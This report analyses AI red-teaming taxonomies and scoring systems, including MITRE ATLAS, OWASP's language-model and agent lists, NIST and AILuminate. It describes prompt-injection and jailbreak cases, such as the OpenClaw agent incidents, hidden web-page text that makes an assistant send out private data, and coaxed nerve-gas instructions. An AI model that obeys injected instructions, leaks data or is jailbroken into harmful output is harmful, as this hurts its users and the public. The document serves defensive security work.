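The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by about 53% in the eight months to May 2026. ATT&CK's list for business networks grew by only 19% in about four years, from the 191 techniques that Virkud and colleagues studied to 227.

Much of the growth in ATLAS concerns language models and agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that the spring 2025 release added 19 techniques for attacking generative AI. One is planting false material in the documents a model consults before it answers. The September 2025 release added another 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including ways to corrupt an agent's memory and steal passwords from its settings. MITRE developed the new entries on agents with Zenity, a company that sells agent security.

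In 2024, MITRE also set up a project called Secure AI to expand ATLAS with help from industry. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project had helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. ATLAS had also moved to monthly releases. The 16 contributing companies included Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as five banks and a hospital operator.

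The project has started turning catalogue entries into tests that others can run. The first tests use prompt injection against company chatbots, and their code lets the tester choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to add them to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks.

### What the maturity labels mean

ATLAS includes both crimes and demonstrations. In September 2025, MITRE added a field called technique maturity, which helps readers tell them apart. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Website users can now filter techniques by maturity.

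The field is in ATLAS's public data file, so anyone can count the techniques in each class. In the table of techniques from MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, eight of the ten maturity labels are "demonstrated", two are "realized" and none is "feasible". This sample is small, and the shares for ATLAS as a whole could be quite different because MITRE chose these techniques to describe attacks that had already worked on a real product.

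The labels record the strongest evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it. A technique that one criminal used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE (2026) nevertheless treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". The labels also depend on victims disclosing attacks, so a technique may stay at "demonstrated" long after criminals have started using it.

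### Mapping the OpenClaw incidents

OpenClaw can carry out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. It connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. MITRE investigated four incidents that became public between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and published its report on 9 February.

In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the public internet. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the ATLAS record, divides the incident into ten steps across nine tactics. Searching for exposed pages counts as Reconnaissance, and reading passwords for connected services from the agent's configuration file counts as Credential Access. The researcher also used the chat window to make the agent run its skills (Execution) and gained full control of the isolated environment where the agent was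 running (Privilege Escalation).

This breakdown gives a defender several ways to intervene. The owner could hide the control page from the internet, store the passwords elsewhere, or require a person to approve the agent's actions. Any of these might have prevented some of the damage, even if the others had failed. A one-line description such as "exposed control page" would suggest only the first of these fixes.

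The other incidents involved a skill with a hidden malicious prompt, a link that gave an attacker control of the user's computer after one click, and a web page with instructions that let an attacker control the agent remotely. MITRE mapped all four incidents and found recurring techniques, including prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. The report suggests mitigations for most of the techniques, but three entries are marked only "Still Under Investigation".

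In all four cases, researchers discovered the weakness or staged the attack, so the investigation shows what an attacker could do to OpenClaw but not what attackers were doing. MITRE also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", although a technique is supposed to be general enough to describe attacks on many systems. Some of the seven may be procedures for techniques that ATLAS already had.

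### AI in ATT&CK itself

ATT&CK has started to include AI as well. Version 19, from April 2026, has an entry for written material that attackers use to deceive people, such as phishing messages and fake job advertisements. In its comparison with the previous version, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense quotes a description that covers text written by hand, bought or produced with AI tools, so AI is the attacker's tool here rather than the target.

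Version 20 of ATT&CK went further, adding "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reported that the additions included prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. Both were already in ATLAS.

A tester who hijacks a company's email agent can now describe the attack using either ATT&CK or ATLAS. This makes it easier for ordinary security teams to include AI in their work, but it also means that two reports of the same finding can differ in one more way. MITRE's cross-references between the catalogues help only partly. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS explicitly linked to 33 of them. The researchers had to match the rest to ATLAS using their own judgment.

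### Whether ATLAS can repeat ATT&CK's success

ATLAS has some of the advantages that helped ATT&CK. MITRE publishes both catalogues in the same format and has adapted ATT&CK's browsing and annotation software for ATLAS. OWASP links risks on its lists to ATLAS techniques, and OpenClaw's maintainers have adopted ATLAS in their *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. The consultancy Thoughtworks was more cautious. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) praises the shared vocabulary but puts ATLAS in the "Assess" category, for things worth exploring.

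ATLAS's main disadvantage is that it draws on fewer observed attacks. Its 57 case studies include exercises and demonstrations, whereas ATT&CK has 61 campaigns and profiles of 182 attacker groups. Researchers have reasons to prefer clever attacks, which make better papers and talks. If criminals mostly use simpler ones, testers who work through ATLAS could spend their time on the wrong attacks.

If ATLAS waited for more crimes, testers would learn about each attack only after it had hurt someone. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for gaps in areas such as content safety. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the objection is reasonable. A catalogue limited to what attackers have done cannot also list everything they might do next. The maturity labels are a sensible compromise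 if people use them.

Frequent revision is a smaller problem. A test report that lists ATLAS techniques from September 2025 may be hard to compare with one from May 2026, because a technique missing from the earlier report may not have been in ATLAS yet. MITRE also renames entries, as when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". ATT&CK changes too. In April 2026, MITRE replaced its Defense Evasion tactic with two others, one for hiding from security tools and one for disabling them. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) puts deleting logs under the second. Testers can deal with most of this by recording which version they used.

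The role of vendors is more worrying. A company that sells protection for AI agents benefits if the standard catalogue contains many attacks on agents, especially ones that its product can stop. ATT&CK relies on vendors too, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists staff of ESET, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks among the contributors to version 19. The difference is that a vendor staging a demonstration chooses the attack, while one reporting a real intrusion describes what somebody else chose to do. The banks and other buyers in the Secure AI project have less reason to exaggerate the threat, so their involvement may help to correct this.

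ATLAS could well become the usual vocabulary for attacks on AI, but that would not show that AI red-teamers apply its labels consistently. Almost a decade after ATT&CK began, security vendors were still applying its labels inconsistently. A useful trial would give analysts at several firms the same incident records, have them assign ATLAS techniques independently, and measure how much their answers overlap. MITRE could use its 57 existing case studies for this and compare the analysts' labels with its own.

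## The OWASP Top 10 lists, from web applications to AI agents

Few clients would pay a tester to try every technique in ATLAS. Each of OWASP's Top 10 lists narrows the choice to ten broad risks, in order of importance. The first list, for web applications, dates from 2003. OWASP added one for applications built on large language models in 2023 and another for AI agents in December 2025. Its basis for choosing entries has varied over the years and has included anecdotes, test data, expert opinion, votes and records of incidents.

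### How OWASP chooses the web risks

Jeff Williams, who started the web list with Dave Wichers, admits that the 2003 edition was "just anecdotal". In Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams explains that the project later invited anyone to contribute data, which it used to select and rank the entries. The leaders also asked experts which risks developers were neglecting. In 2007, this led them to add cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. In 2013, they also added software libraries with known flaws.

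The amount of data behind the OWASP Top 10 for web applications has grown quickly. Paganini (2017), in *2017 OWASP Top 10 Final Release is out, what's new?*, reports that the 2017 edition used data from 23 contributors on more than 114,000 applications. The current 2025 edition draws on more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing software. The 2025 list starts with Broken Access Control, which covers flaws that let users see or do things they shouldn't, and ends with Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, which covers software that fails unsafely when something unexpected happens.

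Contributors report on the applications they examined, so OWASP can estimate how common a flaw is, and these estimates can overturn expert opinion. In April 2017, Williams cited cross-site request forgery as an expert choice that "tons of data" still supported. OWASP left it out of the final list that November because modern development frameworks dealt with it and fewer than 5% of applications had it.

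Some biases remain even with more data. Contributors can only report flaws they looked for, and a flaw that a scanner detects in seconds will turn up more often than one that takes a day of manual work to find. If testers then use the list to decide where to look, the next round of data will contain more of the same flaws.

### From awareness document to test standard

OWASP describes the Top 10 as a way to raise awareness, and the list has no legal force of its own. Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline. It appears in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and companies' internal engineering standards, partly because it is free to read. Testing firms also rely on it, and the sellers that Knowles and colleagues interviewed named it more often than any other source.

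The Top 10 is a poor test standard because two testers can truthfully report that they tested for the same entry after doing very different amounts of work. To test for broken access control, the first entry on the list, one tester might change the customer number in a web address and see whether someone else's account appears. Another might try every function of the application with every type of user account.

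For verification, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a much longer list of specific requirements. One is that the application must enforce access rules on the server, where users cannot tamper with them. ASVS is detailed enough that researchers have based test cases on it for an experiment. OWASP also publishes the Web Security Testing Guide, which explains how to run the tests. A client who wants comparable results from two firms would do better to specify ASVS requirements in the contract than to ask for "an OWASP Top 10 test".

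### The dispute over the 2017 draft

When buyers treat a list as a standard, a new entry can create demand for products that address it. In April 2017, OWASP released a draft of that year's web list that merged two older entries on access control and added entries on poorly protected programming interfaces and "Insufficient Attack Protection". Under the latter, an application that could not detect and respond to an attack would have a weakness, even if the attacker found no way in.

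Williams was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold runtime application self-protection (RASP), software that detects and blocks attacks from inside a running application. Critics said the new entry favoured Contrast. Williams said people had made a similar accusation about the previous edition, involving another security firm, Aspect.

Williams called it misguided to suggest any motive other than concern for security. He argued that attackers could probe most applications undetected until they found a weakness, and that years of telling developers to write cleaner code had not solved the problem. The entry did not require RASP, he said, because developers could take simple measures such as identifying impossible requests, and free tools existed. More than 20 vendors sold RASP in any case. He added that Contrast benefited far more from older entries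 such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form.

That last argument is weak because the critics were asking how much a new entry would add to Contrast's sales, and the older entries were already on the list. The number of rival vendors is not very reassuring either, since it shows only that Contrast would have had to share the benefit. Williams had a better case for the entry itself, because an application that lets someone guess passwords for hours without raising an alarm has a problem even if no guess is correct.

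OWASP's senior staff member for projects defended the process on the foundation's blog. The call for data had been public since May 2016, anyone could download the data, and OWASP had released the draft early enough for people to object. The staff member had seen no violation of OWASP's rules and invited anyone who had seen one to submit a complaint, but conceded that the process was imperfect and that vendors saw winners and losers in every edition.

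Openness offers protection here only if enough people take part, and Williams complained that very few contributed. OWASP took comments until the end of June and held working sessions at a meeting in London. It had planned to publish the final list in July or August, but Paganini reported its release in November. The final list dropped both new entries and instead included Insufficient Logging and Monitoring, which covers some of the same ground. This entry requires a company to be able to notice an attack, but does not require its applications to block one.

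By publishing a draft, OWASP let outsiders change the list before it became final. The outcome does not show that Williams acted improperly.

### Three editions for language models

Steve Wilson founded the language-model list. Its first version came out in August 2023 and a revision followed in October, according to DeepStrike (2026), a security company. OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. The table, based on Respan's comparison, lists each risk under its latest name and shows where it ranked.

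| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
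| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – |

Prompt injection has come first in every edition. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed Wilson about the 2026 list, reports that prompt injection once seemed comparable to SQL injection. Careful developers can largely avoid SQL injection by sending commands to the database separately from user input, but they have no equivalent fix for a language model.

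The 2025 edition removed two entries. OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption, which covers attackers who run up large bills, overload a service or copy a model by querying it. It split Insecure Plugin Design between Supply Chain and Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. An example of excessive agency is a mail assistant that can send messages but only needs to read them.

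Two entries were new in 2025. System Prompt Leakage covers attackers who extract a developer's hidden instructions to the model. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers systems that search a store of documents and pass the results to a model. If several companies share such a store, for instance, one company's question might retrieve another's documents.

In 2026, OWASP kept all ten categories but changed the rank of eight. It renamed System Prompt Leakage as Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to include descriptions of the model's tools and other text that users do not see. It placed instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection. Improper Output Handling, which covers software that passes a model's output to a browser or database without checking it, fell to last place even though OWASP had expanded it.

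These moves make the numbers unreliable as labels. "LLM06" refers to Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. Old editions also stay in circulation. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026) found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest after the new one had appeared elsewhere on the site. According to DeepStrike, this was still the case in November.

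A client also cannot tell from the list which risks a tester could examine. Respan points out that a tester can look for some risks by chatting with the system, but needs access to the developer's build process, models and data sources to examine Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning. If the tester had only a chat window, the report should mark those two entries as untested.

### How the 2026 edition combines votes and incidents

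OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions solely by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the decision.

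The project's leaders gave the incidents less weight than the vote so that one unusual year could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a weight of one quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differed widely.

The following scores are invented to show how this could work. Each of five risks gets up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the incidents, and the combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

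| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70.00 |
| C | 55 | 40 | 51.25 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 53.75 |
| E | 30 | 95 | 46.25 |

D overtakes C because the voters saw little difference between them and D has more incidents. But A stays first despite having the fewest incidents, and E stays last despite having the most. To overtake another risk, a risk must lead on incidents by more than three times the number of points it trails by in the vote. E trails C by 25 points in the vote, so it would need a lead of more than 75 on incidents, but its lead is only 55. Since no lead can exceed 100, incidents can never make up for a vote deficit of 34 points or more.

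The influence of the incidents also depends on how widely their scores vary. If all the incident scores fell between 40 and 60, they could overturn a lead in the vote only if it was smaller than 7 points. The vote would then decide almost everything, even though the incidents would still have a weight of one-quarter.

A change in rank since 2025 does not show how much the incidents mattered either, because practitioners may have changed their votes too. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the largest rise on the list, that of Unbounded Consumption, to the vote. Both the incidents and the vote supported Excessive Agency's rise of three places.

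The language-model list also differs from the web list in using a collection of incidents as evidence. The contributors to the web list examined a known number of applications, so OWASP could calculate the share that had a given flaw. There is no such total for incidents, so a hundred of them could mean that a flaw is common, or that it is rare but affects a very popular product. AI red-teamers could help by pooling their test results, including the tests in which they found nothing.

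Vendors also have an interest in this list. Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company, and *The hardest AI security problems ...* (Constantin, 2026) advises readers to keep both roles in mind. The press release promoting the list (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) announced four new sponsors and quoted Zenity, the agent-security vendor that contributed to ATLAS, welcoming the rise of Excessive Agency. The incident data agreed with the vote on that rise, which makes it harder to dismiss as marketing.

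### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count is low because defences are good, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the attack would be without them.

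This could be true. Few people in rich countries die of measles today, but that is no argument against the vaccine. But the same reasoning could justify keeping any entry on the list, whatever the evidence. If many incidents are taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and few incidents as evidence that people are defending against it, no incident count could contradict the practitioners' opinion.

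The explanation is also hard to reconcile with what OWASP's leaders say elsewhere. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, effective defences must be outside the model and limit what it can reach when an attack succeeds. But the high ranking of Excessive Agency in the incident data suggests many systems lack those limits.

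Under-reporting would also produce a low count. A company that discovers an injection attack on its internal assistant has little reason to tell the public. Companies may also fail to recognise an attack, because the evidence could be one sentence in an email that an employee has since deleted.

The choice of databases also affects the ranking. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many organisations use, so they are likely to omit a weakness in a chatbot that one bank built for itself. They also include flaws that researchers found before any attacker did, whereas a database of harms records events that affected someone. Because the ranking adds the two together, it depends partly on how many records each one supplied.

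The sorting may also have lowered the count. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send a customer list to a stranger. This is both prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information, and it happened because the assistant had permission to send mail. A classifier limited to one category might well label the attack by its result rather than its cause. OWASP's own diagram of the risks, as Eric describes it, has ways into a system on the outer ring, things that make an attack worse in the middle and the final damage at the centre, so several entries can describe one attack.

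OWASP could not classify 1,075 records, about 14% of the total. Injection could be over-represented among them, because a short news item about a chatbot that leaked data may not mention how the attacker did it. In the extreme case where all 1,075 were injection attacks, injection would return to the top ten.

OWASP could test these explanations by letting the classifiers assign several categories to an incident and checking whether the count for injection rises. It could also compare the results from each database and have people sort a sample by hand. Incident counts alone cannot show the effect of defences, so OWASP would also need to compare attacks on well-defended and poorly defended systems. Until then, under-reporting and the sorting method seem at least as plausible as good defences. Injection may still deserve first place, but the incident data do not confirm it.

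### Why misinformation ranked higher in the incidents than in the vote

Voters and the incident data disagreed most about misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom of the list and the incident data placed near the top. The entry covers false or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person or other software. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report about it, which leads an engineer to spend three hours looking for the flaw.

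Invicti thinks practitioners are judging the risk by how people once used language models, when a wrong answer stayed in the chat window. Mend.io suggests they focus on attackers and so overlook failures that happen without one. Some voters may also have doubted that misinformation belongs on a security list.

A simpler explanation is that the databases capture public mistakes better than secret attacks. Anyone can notice when a chatbot gives a false answer, and the victim often has a reason to complain in public, but a successful injection attack may leave no visible sign. This difference would push misinformation up and prompt injection down, which is what happened in both cases.

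Incident counts also don't measure how much harm each incident did. Fifty incidents that each wasted someone's afternoon would outnumber one theft of a hospital's patient records. The voters could therefore be right that misinformation is less serious, even if they underestimated how often it happens. The evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret, and OWASP responded cautiously by moving misinformation from ninth place to seventh.

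### Models as components and models as actors

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Wilson said that agents had moved from experiments into real use that year and had brought a different class of threats. The entries include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, corrupting its memory and exploiting people's trust in it. Others cover risks in groups of agents, such as insecure messages between them and errors that spread from one to the next.

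The 2026 language-model list defines where its scope ends and the agentic list's begins. It covers a model that is a component of an application, such as one that summarises a document when a user clicks a button. The agentic list covers a model that acts: it can use tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Mend.io turns this distinction into three questions: whether the model can call tools, whether it remembers earlier sessions, and what it can change.

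Both lists apply to many real products. Excessive Agency is on the component list, yet a model cannot have too many permissions unless it has some way to act. If an attacker tricks a mail assistant into forwarding private messages, one tester could report it as Excessive Agency and another as tool misuse from the agentic list. OWASP advises reading both lists. A new appendix to the 2026 edition also helps readers translate between labels by linking each of the edition's risks to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list, ATT&CK and ATLAS, and it specifies which versions it used.

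Some critics think the emphasis on limiting agents is a mistake. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it could make it less secure. This objection has some merit against rules that require human approval for every small repair, but much less against the entry's basic advice, because an agent that repairs code rarely needs access to payroll.

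## Security flaws and harmful content in the same frameworks

OWASP's list of risks for language models includes both prompt injection, which requires an attacker, and misinformation, which often does not. Other AI red-teaming frameworks also mix security flaws with harmful content. Security taxonomies classify failures by what an attacker gains, such as secrets, control of a system or the power to disrupt it, while content taxonomies classify them by how the output affects people.

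Microsoft says its red team must look for both security failures and failures of "responsible AI", such as hateful or unfair output. The team therefore needs two sets of terms. Its account of testing 100 products describes stolen data and passwords in terms from ATT&CK, and hate speech and violent content in terms from Microsoft's own content filter. If a tester makes an email assistant forward a private message and then write a threat in its owner's name, the report needs both sets, even if a single prompt caused both failures.

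### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, known as AI 100-2. For generative AI, it has four main attacker goals:

- **Availability breakdown:** stopping other people from using the system.
- **Integrity violation:** making the system serve the attacker's purposes, for example by recommending a fraudulent product.
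- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information, such as training data or a user's emails.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output.

Misuse enablement is the newest of the four. Cisco explains that NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI (AI that uses patterns in past data to make predictions) had only the other three.

The taxonomy also records what the attacker must be able to do. Some attackers can only send prompts, while others can alter the training data, the model itself, or the documents and web pages that the model reads. An attacker who controls a web page can harm an assistant's user without using the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. Because the taxonomy separates goals from techniques, the same technique can appear under several goals. Direct prompt injection, in which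 the attacker is the user, appears under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection appears under every goal except misuse enablement.

The taxonomy leaves out much of what content testers look for. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as misuse enablement but do not list the content that a model should refuse to produce. They explain that developers forbid different things, but that attackers often use the same methods to get around the restrictions. The taxonomy also excludes failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccurate answers.

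### The AILuminate hazard categories

AILuminate is a set of benchmarks from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests chatbots for 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning they are harmful in some products but not others.

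Each category has a definition of acceptable and unacceptable replies. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. In a story, though, one bank robber may encourage another. General information that anyone could find with a search engine is usually acceptable. The judges assess the reply and use the prompt only as context, so a harmless reply to a sinister question passes.

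Specialised advice covers financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. Judges check whether the reply includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. This makes judging easier, but a chatbot can pass after giving the wrong dose of a medicine if it includes a disclaimer, and it fails if it gives the right dose without one.

### An attempt to cover both

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI known as AI 600-1, puts security and content in one list of 12 risks. Information security appears alongside harmful bias, hateful content and confabulation, which is false output stated confidently. The list also includes environmental impacts, which a red-teamer could not discover by attacking a chatbot.

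This breadth makes the list less clear. NIST names some risks after their outcome and others after their source or the thing at risk, so the entries overlap. In a footnote, NIST suggests regrouping them into technical failures, misuse by people and risks to society, but data privacy then appears in all three groups. The entry on information security covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that AI makes easier. A company that counted its findings under this entry could therefore include the theft of a model and a phishing email written by a model in the same total.

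### Four hard cases

The table shows how the three frameworks would treat four failures, and who would probably have to repair them.

| Case | AI 100-2 | AILuminate v1.0 | AI 600-1 | Likely repairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | Out of scope | No clear category | Confabulation | Product team |
| Hidden text in a web page makes an assistant send out private data | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise | Privacy, but only if the data appear in the reply | Data privacy, information security | Security engineers |
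| A user coaxes out instructions for making nerve gas | Jailbreak, misuse enablement | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Model developer's safety team |
| An honest question draws a biased answer | Out of scope | Not covered, unless the answer is hateful | Harmful bias | Staff who train and evaluate the model |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are free for 90 days when the real limit is 30. Nobody attacked the chatbot, so the mistake is outside AI 100-2. If a fraudster had planted the false policy in a document the chatbot consults, the same answer would be an integrity violation. A strict judge using AILuminate might treat refund terms as legal or financial advice, but a disclaimer would then excuse the mistake. The product team could make the chatbot quote the published policy word for word, but someone else at the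 shop would have to decide whether to honour the promise.

For the hidden text, testers would look in different places depending on the framework. The assistant may show its user a harmless summary of the web page while sending the user's data to the attacker. AILuminate's judges evaluate only the reply to a single prompt, so they would miss the leak. Security engineers could fix the problem without retraining the model, for example by blocking the assistant from sending data to unfamiliar addresses. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection attacks are possible.

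If a user tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for making nerve gas, the reply counts as a failure under AI 100-2 because the user got past a restriction, and under AILuminate because it would help someone make a weapon. Tricking a chatbot into swearing is also a jailbreak, but swearing is not one of AILuminate's hazards. If a user simply asks for the nerve gas recipe and gets it, the reply is a serious violation under AILuminate, even though no one has bypassed a restriction. The model's developer could respond with more safety training, but a company that only rents the model may have to rely on a filter.

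MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents resistance to jailbreaks as a measure of security, although the benchmark counts harmful replies rather than breaches of a computer system.

The biased answer may be the hardest of the four to detect, because it can seem reasonable on its own. A tester could ask which hobbies would suit a shy boy, then ask the same about a shy girl and compare the answers. Ghosh and colleagues report early work on such a test, using pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. AILuminate 1.0 covers a biased reply only if it also falls under another hazard, for example because it demeans or dehumanises people. A filter is unlikely to help much, since there may be nothing to block in either answer, so the people who train and evaluate the model have to fix the problem.

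### How severe is each failure?

A client with a list of findings needs to know which to fix first. For software flaws, the usual guide is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Gomstyn and Jonker explain in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* that it produces a severity score for a flaw and a line of text that records the characteristics behind the score. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 9 or above is "critical".

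The calculation is easiest to follow in version 3.1, which many organisations still use. For a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user involvement

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

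The attack that hides text in the web page works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77) and doesn't require the attacker to have an account (0.85), but the victim must ask the assistant to read the page (0.62). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. The assistant leaks all of the user's private data but changes and disrupts nothing, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or "medium".

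The same method gives the nerve gas instructions a score of 0. The user has stolen no data, altered no files and stopped no service, so C, I and A are all 0, and CVSS gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0 however easy it is to exploit. A scorer who thought this absurd could argue that the chatbot had lost integrity, because it did something its developer had forbidden. If anyone could carry out the jailbreak without an account or another person's help, a low loss of integrity would score 5.3 and a high loss would score 7.5. CVSS scorers also disagree about ordinary software flaws, but here they would first have to decide whether there was a flaw to score.

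Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from 2023, replaced the earlier formula with a ranking of combinations of characteristics, but a flaw with no impact on any system still scores 0. It also lets users record that a flaw could injure someone, which is useful for a hacked insulin pump but not for a biased answer.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to agents. In version 0.8, the scorer starts from a CVSS 4.0 score, then rates the agent on ten factors that could make the flaw more dangerous and combines the ratings into an Agentic AI Risk Score. A threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences adjust the result. Lakera, which sells AI security products, argues that a flaw that looks moderate under CVSS can become catastrophic once an agent has tools and can act on its own.

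AIVSS could improve the score for the hidden text because it is meant to measure autonomy, and an assistant that sends emails unsupervised is more dangerous than one that shows each draft to its user. AIVSS helps less with content harm because its additional factors describe the agent rather than what the agent tells people, and even a chatbot without memory or tools can explain how to make nerve gas.

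OWASP also warns about the arithmetic. Ratings such as "medium" and "high" are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distances between levels. Adding and multiplying them can make the final score look more precise than the judgments behind it.

Content benchmarks have their own problems with severity. AILuminate 1.0 classes each reply as either violating its standard or not, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of violating replies. A reply that encourages vandalism therefore lowers the overall score as much as one that explains how to make nerve gas, although the separate grades for each hazard would show the difference. The grades are also mostly relative. "Good" means a system gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as a reference system, so a system with that grade could still give many violating replies.

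*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer, more detailed version of the standard. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 for "legitimization" (how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and from 0 to 2 for "enablement" (how much practical help it gives). A reply that condemns poisoning and then gives a working recipe would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. Each hazard has its own rules for turning these scores into a verdict. The scores measure how much a reply could help a criminal, but not how many people the crime could hurt.

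### One taxonomy or two

A merged taxonomy would make some failures harder to overlook. If security testers and content testers work from separate lists, each group may assume that the other is checking for invented refund policies. AI 600-1 includes all four cases, and a manager could use it to put a product's risks in one report. But listing a failure does not make anyone responsible for fixing it. AI 100-2 and AILuminate also omit the refund policy and the biased answer because of how their scope was chosen, so MLCommons could fill these gaps by adding hazards to AILuminate without merging the two taxonomies.

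Merging the lists might also help with attacks that cause several kinds of harm. An injection could steal a user's contacts and then send them abusive messages, and testers with separate lists might report these as two unrelated problems. But a merged list may still split the attack across categories. In AI 600-1, it would fall under data privacy, information security and hateful content.

The best argument for separate taxonomies is that attacks and harms can combine in almost any way. Maple and colleagues call them "orthogonal" dimensions, because an attacker can use one method to seek many kinds of harmful content, or many methods to seek the same kind. Their results cover 11 attacks and 11 hazards, so a merged list would need 121 entries to include every combination, while two separate lists need 22 in total.

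Keeping the dimensions separate also lets them measure an attack's effect. They gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and judged the replies by the same standard. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Three models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak or failed to understand the disguised request. A list that treated "jailbreak" and "weapons advice" as alternative labels would hide these differences.

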